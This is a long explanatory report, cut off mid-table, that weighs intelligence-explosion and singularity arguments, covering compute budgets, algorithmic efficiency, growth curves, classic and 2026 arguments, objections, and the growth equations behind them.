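# Judging claims of a technological singularity: what the intelligence-explosion argument assumes about computing power, data and speed

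## How AI systems improve, and what “singularity” means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that ordinary prediction fails. People use the term for several different claims. The best known today is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which is better still at the research, until years of progress in AI take months or less. Whether that could happen depends partly on how many chips a laboratory has and what it uses them for, so this section begins with how companies make and improve AI models.

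### What goes into a better model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to process text. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each step the training program adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better at predicting the next word. Later stages reward the model for helpful answers, or for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use.

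How good the model is depends on how much computing power ("compute") the developer uses for training, on the data, and on the algorithms. "Algorithms" here loosely means whatever the developer knows about turning compute and data into ability, including the design of the model, the training procedure and the low-level code that keeps the chips in use.

Researchers find better ways to train AI models mostly by experiment, because theory can rarely identify in advance which ideas will work. To test an idea, a researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, then compares the two. She then repeats the test at a larger size, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. The ideas that still help go into the next full-scale training run.

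Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, diagram this process. Training compute, data and efficient algorithms lead to capable models, while human researchers and experiments lead to better algorithms. Capable models also lead to better algorithms, since a model that can write code and run experiments can help with the research. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Two of the economists work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and warn in a METR note that the phrase has conflicting definitions. Some people use it for any feedback at all, while others use it only when humans are no longer involved in the work. The broad definition is more useful because it leaves open how much of the work is automated.

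### One stock of chips, several jobs

Training compute is the computing power used to make the final model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute is used to run finished models, whether to answer customers or to write code for the laboratory's own researchers.

Experiments, rather than final training runs, are probably the main expense of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments, defined broadly as training that did not directly shape the weights of any public product. They mention similar ratios for Chinese companies. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference, a gap that matters because this share covers the cost of running AI systems as researchers.

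The distinction matters because the jobs compete for the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips for research and uses 10 for the final training run and 90 for experiments. If it then uses 45 of the experiment chips to run AI agents as researchers, it has many more researchers but can run only half as many experiments. The agents might choose experiments well enough to make up for the loss, but an argument that counts the added researchers without the lost experiments is incomplete.

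### Counting progress in algorithms

Progress in chips can be measured in operations per second, but progress in algorithms needs a different measure. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 300 units of compute to produce a certain model, and this year's methods produce an equally good one with 100, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

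Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it combines the two kinds of progress. If the laboratory that used 300 units last year uses 300 again with the new methods, it gets what would have required 900 units under the old ones. If it also doubles its training compute to 600 units, its effective compute is 1,800, six times last year's figure. A factor of two comes from hardware and a factor of three from better methods.

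The threefold figure is close to real estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that puts the gain at 3 times a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, on its original text-prediction measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Estimates that cover every stage of training range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, so readers should be careful with any calculation that uses a single number.

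The gain also seems to depend on the size of the model. One estimate in the same paper has pretraining efficiency growing 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. Multiplying compute by a single rate of algorithmic progress assumes that the rate is the same for models of all sizes, which may not be true. A gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed for an existing ability. New abilities come when the developer uses the saved compute to build a more capable model, and how much capability a given saving adds is a separate question.

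### Measuring what the models can do

Arguments about acceleration often use two measures of capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). A statistical procedure estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, which puts models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. The scale has no natural zero, so scores can be compared by the number of points between them but not by percentage.

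METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes or take all day.

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations but concede that both measures have flaws. Neither accounts for how much compute went into a model, so a rise in either can come from better algorithms, more compute, or both.

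### Types of growth

"Accelerating" is another loose word. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 each year | Exponential: doubles each year | Super-exponential, no singularity: multiplier starts at 2 and doubles yearly | Super-exponential, singularity at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2 |
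| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 2,097,152 | no finite value |

The types differ in their percentage rate of growth. In the linear column it falls from 100% in the first year to 20% in the fifth, while in the exponential column it stays at 100%. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, as it does in the last two columns.

The last column follows the formula 6/(6 − t), where t is the year. It is the smallest of the four until year 5, when it catches up with the linear one. It then reaches 60 at year 5.9 and 600 at year 5.99. A modelled quantity that exceeds every finite level before a fixed date, as this one does before year 6, has a finite-time singularity. The column next to it has no such date, although its numbers are far larger for most of the table. The steepness of a curve on a chart is therefore poor evidence for or against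 a singularity.

Most models of an intelligence explosion use an equation of the form dA/dt = kAᵖ, meaning that the speed at which capability A grows is a constant k times A raised to some power p. With p = 0 growth is linear, with p = 1 it is exponential, and with any p above 1 it ends in a finite-time singularity (the last column has p = 2). No value of p produces the growth in the column beside it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that anyone who uses this equation assumes, perhaps without noticing, that all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity.

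The same paper's author doubts that anybody in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "infinite progress" as one meaning of the term and adds that few if any people find it plausible. Something will run out first, whether chips, energy or things left to discover. This is a weaker objection to the models than it looks, because a model can be accurate over a limited range. Exponential growth can describe a young population very well even though no population grows for ever, and a curve with a singularity could likewise fit AI progress over a large range of capabilities before it stopped fitting. However, the date of the singularity on such a curve should not be read as a forecast. Usage also differs. Cunningham and colleagues keep the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to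 infinity in finite time, although years of progress in a few months would be explosive enough for most purposes.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of computing. In it, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. This is Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, although people often quote it as von Neumann's own statement, and it does not mention thinking machines.

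Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. Vinge described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". He compared it to a wall that science-fiction writers had begun to run into, because the harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached something they could not imagine. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he explained that he meant the word in its mathematical sense of a place where some regularity breaks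 down, where nothing need become infinite but what lies beyond is harder to know.

Vinge's central claim is about prediction. He also expected much faster progress, and wrote of a "runaway", but either claim could be true without the other. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line past the human level. Progress doesn't accelerate in this model, yet the world afterwards might be quite unforeseeable to people living before. Computer hardware, by contrast, improved exponentially for decades, but so steadily that Vinge based his dates on the curve. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up therefore does not show that the future has become unknowable. Nor can anyone test the claim that the future is unknowable by measuring growth, since it implies no particular rate.

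By 2009 Sandberg could list nine senses of "singularity", with Vinge's under "prediction horizon" and Good's under "intelligence explosion". Popular use still varies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who brought the word to a wide audience, expects human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) defined the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. That threshold is low under the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, and it is quite different from what Vinge meant. The Week's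 *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the executives making such claims had not defined their terms, and on that point he seems to be right.

The feedback loop became measurable in 2026. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80% of the code its developers approved in May, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*. METR later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models, and found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Some of the people building AI now also warn of an intelligence explosion. In a September paper, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in urging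 governments to act before automated AI research sets one off, according to Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*.

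## Deciding which claim is being made

People who predict an intelligence explosion make different claims. Some claim only that AI will make AI research faster. Others claim that the research will then keep accelerating without further help from people, which requires extra premises and much more evidence. It helps to write out the argument, find the premise the rest depends on, and see how strong a conclusion that premise can support.

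### Good and Chalmers

The original argument is short. It comes from Good (1966), *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, which many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows.

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
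3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. So there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends mainly on the step from statement 3 to statement 4. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy statement 3, but that progress would be too slow to call an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good takes for granted that the first machine builds a second, which builds a third, and so on. Even if this happens, the gains could shrink or the rounds could get longer.

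The philosopher David Chalmers spelled the repetition out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a slightly compressed form, he argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. AI will lead to AI+, because people can extend the methods that produce AI, such as machine learning.
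3. A system significantly more intelligent than its maker can build a successor significantly more intelligent than itself.
4. Enough of these steps add up to AI++.
5. So there will be AI++, unless a war, a ban or plain lack of interest gets in the way.

Here the argument depends on premise 3, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this thesis as the argument's "most crucial assumption". In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

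The thesis matters because machines could keep building better machines forever without reaching AI++. Suppose AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers also considers a case where a 10% gain is followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

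He says the thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. In its defence, he notes that it only has to hold for enough steps, not for ever. It also doesn't have to be about intelligence. Any ability that helps to create more of itself, most obviously programming, would do, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. This condition is needed because programming ability might explode while wisdom hardly improved. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities for much the same reason.

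Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker about time than it sounds. He stipulates that AI++ comes "soon after" AI+, and that "soon after" means within decades. At a month per generation, 49 generations take about four years, but at two years each they take 98 years. He uses a separate idea, the speed explosion, to argue for faster change. If computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are computer programs, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

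### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the argument as an equation in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

1. As the system becomes more intelligent, it supplies more of the effort that improves it.
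2. Recalcitrance does not rise fast enough to cancel the extra effort.
3. So the system's intelligence grows faster and faster.

The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, and the effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance also doubles, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence, the model has a finite-time singularity.

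In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence has doubled by 7.5 months, grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. These figures match a model in which the machine and outside researchers contribute equally at the start, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. That last assumption is generous, and the fraction gives no reason to believe it.

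### The software argument and the wider one

Recent versions begin with AI that can do a research job, so they don't need a machine that surpasses people at everything. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips:

1. AI will be able to do all the research and development that goes into AI.
2. A laboratory can then run far more automated researchers than it now has human ones, so progress speeds up.
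3. Each software improvement strengthens the automated workforce by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.
4. Neither the shortage of chips for experiments nor the months needed to train a new model stops the process.
5. So progress keeps accelerating, although the hardware stays the same.

This improves on Good's argument by separating the speed-up in premise 2 from the continuing acceleration in the conclusion. The argument depends most on premise 3, which Eth and Davidson support with evidence that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Their case for premise 4 is more tentative. They expect both obstacles to slow progress, but find plausible ways around them.

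The wider form of the argument lets the hardware change as well. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI designs better software, designs better chips, and helps to produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add money. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. More capable AI improves software, chip design and chip production.
2. More capable AI also earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data.
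3. Better software and more hardware together raise capabilities by more than the next improvement gets harder.
4. So progress keeps accelerating.

Premise 3 is easier to satisfy than its counterpart in the software argument, because several weak loops can add up to a strong one. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the loop from capable AI to revenue to more training compute could drive an acceleration by itself. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies, though they don't claim that it is strong enough to do so. But this route is slow, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. A shortage of chips is therefore a good objection to a software explosion but a poor one to the wider argument, and the reverse is true of slow construction.

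### A ladder of conclusions

Conclusions come in different strengths too. From weakest to strongest:

1. A one-off speed-up: AI makes research faster by some factor, and the pace then has no tendency to keep rising.
2. Self-sustaining acceleration: progress is speeding up even though the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power stay fixed.
3. Super-exponential growth: the acceleration lasts over many doublings.
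4. A finite-time singularity: the modelled quantity runs to infinity by a fixed date.

A chart can also show super-exponential growth because a company is hiring people and buying chips ever faster. Such a chart belongs on the third rung only if the acceleration would continue without the extra people and chips.

Full automation of AI research is enough to reach the first rung, provided the laboratory has enough chips to run both the automated researchers and their experiments, but it is not enough by itself to reach the others. Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency doubles every ten months until it automates all of its research, and the next doubling then takes one month. The table shows five things that could happen afterwards.

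| After full automation | Months taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce improves | 1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95, ... | One-off speed-up that fades |
| Difficulty and workforce keep pace | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | One-off speed-up that lasts |
| The workforce pulls ahead until it meets a bottleneck | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.64, ... | Self-sustaining acceleration that stops |
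| The workforce keeps pulling ahead: the tenth doubling takes a tenth of a month | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, ... | Super-exponential growth, no singularity |
| Each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, ... | Finite-time singularity after 5 months |

AI does all the research in every row. The rows differ in how much each improvement helps with the next one, which automation alone doesn't determine. Cunningham and colleagues complain that some writers treat full automation as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, and quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example.

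Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a genuine acceleration can stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process still needs its 50 units. They call such an episode a growth spurt and think AI progress is likely to have them.

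Disagreement about current AI tools often concerns the weaker claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research. Other observers see something more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Such a tool can make its users much faster without making the next one arrive any sooner.

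A claim's importance depends on how much progress it predicts as well as its rung on the ladder, so a higher rung does not always mean a more important claim. In the table's first row, the speed-up fades until the pace is nearly back to normal after 33 months. By then, efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, compared with tenfold at the old pace. A self-sustaining acceleration that began slowly might deliver far less over the same period.

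### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent current statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026. It has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan, they wrote in a personal capacity. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper does not independently confirm the software argument.

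Its central claim is that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, by the mechanism that Eth and Davidson's premises describe.

For the first rung, the paper offers evidence that automation is well under way. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, but OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that period.

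They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write), and an AI working on research tasks used roughly 500,000 tokens for what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate leaves no tokens for customers and assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Even a much smaller number would far exceed the thousands of people who now do this work, but 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's efforts and wait for the same chips.

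The evidence for the stronger claims is weaker, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion but relies on limited data. Evidence on compute is mixed, and data could be a serious constraint in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow. The researchers have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation and no direct evidence about slow steps such as training runs. They accept that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

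Their main calculation starts from historical estimates of how research effort turns into progress in three areas of AI. On average, the estimates imply that after full automation each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

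The calculation has the same form as the last row of the table. Continued indefinitely, it gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which is a finite-time singularity. Chan and colleagues explicitly reject that reading, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also accept that diminishing returns must eventually dominate. So they claim the third rung, super-exponential growth, only over a limited range.

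It is hard to say whether 17 months is too long or too short. The calculation assumes the first doubling happens at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from millions of new researchers. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which could matter more. For two of the three areas, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would fade.

### Two objections to the form of the argument

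François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would not make a very capable octopus. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so improving a brain alone cannot raise intelligence very far. He also argued that science already improves itself, yet its progress looks roughly linear despite enormous growth in effort.

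This is a strong objection to Good, who pictured a single machine that outthinks everyone. It is weaker against the software argument, which places automated researchers in a working laboratory with its code, chips and records of earlier experiments. AI research is also an unusually favourable setting because, as Chan and colleagues note, an AI agent can change a training method, observe the result and see whether the change speeds up its own progress. Chalmers's argument also works with programming ability in place of general intelligence.

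Part of Chollet's objection still holds. An AI's situation has to improve along with the AI, and that situation includes a fixed stock of chips and the patients in a drug trial. This is a reason to expect narrow capabilities to accelerate before broad ones, if they accelerate at all. His objection then becomes a claim about bottlenecks, which people can measure.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth premise, in which defenders of the singularity posit a long period of accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, one that deserves a low probability before the evidence is considered, and finds the evidence far too weak. Good ideas usually get harder to find, and rapid growth often levels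 off. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

One reply is that the September paper's claim requires much less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. For progress to become ten times as fast, the pattern in the paper's calculation has to hold while software quality rises about 360-fold. Past progress has covered a similar range. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. But staff and computing power were growing quickly during that time, so this doesn't show that software could improve as much on its own.

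Defenders can also say that they have begun to supply the missing evidence. Eth and Davidson's estimates and those in the September paper came after Thorstad's article and bear directly on the growth premise. They are rough, but they make it harder to call the premise unsupported. Thorstad also overreaches when he writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. A lack of good evidence is a reason to have low confidence in the hypothesis, but not to conclude that it is false. His objection seems to me decisive against the version of the claim that says "unquestionably", but much weaker against the version that says "could".

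### Placing a claim on the ladder

Five questions are usually enough to place a public statement.

1. What is supposed to grow, and is its rate of growth supposed to rise?
2. Does the speaker assume a fixed number of researchers and chips, or a growing one?
3. Does the speaker give a reason why each improvement should help the next by more than the next gets harder? Without one, the argument supports a one-off speed-up at most.
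4. How long is the acceleration supposed to last, and does it have an end date?
5. Did the speaker say "could" or "will", and under what conditions?

Olson (2026), in a press article on the September paper, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports the authors as saying that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. That sentence doesn't specify what is growing or mention staff or chips, though the article mentions a scenario in which a year's advances take weeks. The sentence gives automation as the only condition. It doesn't explain why one improvement should make the next come sooner, or set a limit on how long the acceleration lasts.

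The sentence's reasoning therefore reaches only the first rung, but its conclusion, in the sense Chan and colleagues intend, needs at least the second. "Will" is also stronger than the paper's "could". Olson's article also reports that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, and lists computing constraints and diminishing returns among the things that could prevent one. A version that matched the paper would read: if AI automates AI research, and if each improvement helps the next more than rising difficulty hinders it, progress could accelerate until years of advances take months.

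## Writing the feedback loop as an equation

The feedback loop can be written as dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. The equation can be solved by hand, and a small change in p greatly alters the solution.

### What the exponent does

Let efficiency start at 1 and grow at a rate that would triple it in a year if the rate held steady. Then k is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. To solve the equation, divide both sides by Aᵖ and integrate, which means adding up the time each small gain takes. For any p except 1, the answer is

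A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

where t is time in years. If p is exactly 1, the answer is A = e^(kt), which is 3ᵗ in this example.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | no finite value |
| 5 | 41 | 243 | no finite value |

With p = 0.8, efficiency keeps growing forever, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes 7.6 months. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 6.4 months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 22 months. The formula gives the same date, because when p is above 1 the square bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), which is 1.8 years here.

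The constant k affects only the pace, so doubling it halves every waiting time without changing the curve's shape. A one-off speed-up therefore corresponds to a rise in k, but acceleration sustains itself only if p is above 1. With a tenfold rise in k, the first ten years of progress would still take only one year.

Values of p close to 1 are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, p = 0.9 gives a 2.8-fold gain and p = 1.1 gives a 3.2-fold gain, and estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ by more than that. After five years the gains are 80-fold and 2,900-fold, and with p = 1.1 the gain becomes infinite during the tenth year. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that an equation like this, without randomness, gives a date for the singularity but no margin of error. Such an equation also can't be used to work out how early an observer could tell acceleration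 from steady exponential growth.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that world population, the earlier example of rapid growth that levels off, roughly followed this equation with p = 2 over a very long stretch of history.

### Jones's research equation

Nothing so far explains why p should have one value rather than another. Most recent work takes the explanation from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

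dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

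growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β = 0.7, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 62% of what it was. Jones explained that technology can still grow steadily because the number of researchers grows. The growth rate is constant when L^λ and A^β rise in proportion, which requires A to double λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. When research effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

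This lets researchers infer r from history. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional model predicts an explosion if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. Estimates of r are disputed. It could also have been above 1 in the past without causing an explosion, because improving an algorithm does not increase the number of human researchers.

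Automated researchers do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out the substitution that recent models make. The amount of AI labour is the computing power that runs it multiplied by its efficiency, so L = compute × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, and p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. The running example with p = 0.8 could come from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, so that r is 0.71. The example with p = 1.5 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which makes r equal to 2. (Readers who go to Ord's paper should know that he uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but the values differ.)

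In this model, r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and their calculation reached a tenfold faster pace in about 17 months. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's idea that λ measures duplication. Lowering λ to 1 and β to 0.72 leaves r unchanged, but the same acceleration then takes about 23 months.

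The substitution L = compute × A also depends on what A measures. If A is inference efficiency, doubling it lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and the substitution is exact. If A is training efficiency, as it has been in this report, a higher A produces better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the workforce, which they call potentially questionable. Ord makes the related complaint that a model in which A is efficiency describes a labour explosion but does not account for what happens as the AI becomes more intelligent. He treats such a model as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on its own intelligence if that were a better use of its time.

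Applying Jones's equation to millions of automated researchers raises a further problem. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on growth rates of a few per cent a year. Nobody has observed what happens to λ when a research workforce grows a hundredfold in months, and λ could well fall.

### The strength of a longer loop

Cunningham and colleagues diagram a feedback loop that also runs through AI capability, which Jones's equation leaves out. They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so in dA/dt = kAᵖ, raising A by 1% raises dA/dt by p%.

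Four elasticities are enough for the basic loop:

- w is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.
- v is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- u is the response of the speed of discovery to research effort.
- s is the response of the speed of discovery to efficiency directly, with research effort held fixed. It is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find.

A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by w%. That raises research effort by v × w%, and the speed of discovery by u × v × w%. So elasticities multiply along a path. Efficiency also affects discovery directly, through s, and the effects of separate paths add up. The total is s + uvw. If it is above 1, then a 1% rise in A makes dA/dt rise by more than 1%, and the growth rate goes up. Subtracting s from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − s gives

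u/(1 − s) × v × w > 1

which is the three-factor condition that Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate. The division is legitimate only if s is below 1. Otherwise progress would not be slowing down even without any help from AI.

Jones's equation is a special case, with s = 1 − β and u = λ, so the first factor is λ/β, which is r. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency, then v × w = 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

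If v × w is something else, r can mislead in either direction. Suppose r is 2, as in the example that blew up after 1.8 years, but a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.4% to research effort. The product is 0.8, so progress slows down. This could happen if AI helped with only some research tasks, or if there were too few chips for experiments. Now suppose r is 0.71 and the same 1% gain adds 1.5% to research effort. The product is 1.07, so progress accelerates although r is below 1. Chan and colleagues suggest this might happen because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a gain in ability is worth more than the same percentage gain in numbers. Knowing r alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether there will be an explosion.

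AI capability has no natural unit, so the value of w depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, but the condition does not. Squaring the capability score doubles w. It also halves v, because a 1% rise in the new score represents half as much real improvement, so v × w stays the same. An experimenter who could measure how research effort responds to efficiency would not need a theory of intelligence to link the two.

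The condition is for acceleration in efficiency. For capability to accelerate too, w must not fall too quickly. If models were approaching a ceiling on what they could do, training efficiency might keep improving at an ever faster pace while the best model hardly improved. Cunningham and colleagues add a fourth term to the condition to allow for changes in w.

### Several loops at once

In the equation so far, only algorithmic progress accumulates, but revenue from better models also buys chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for explosive growth in economies with many such loops. They model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

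An example with two stocks, efficiency and compute, shows how the condition works. The first loop is the earlier p = 0.8 example, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Efficiency up 1% | Compute up 1% | Both up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at which efficiency improves | +0.8% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
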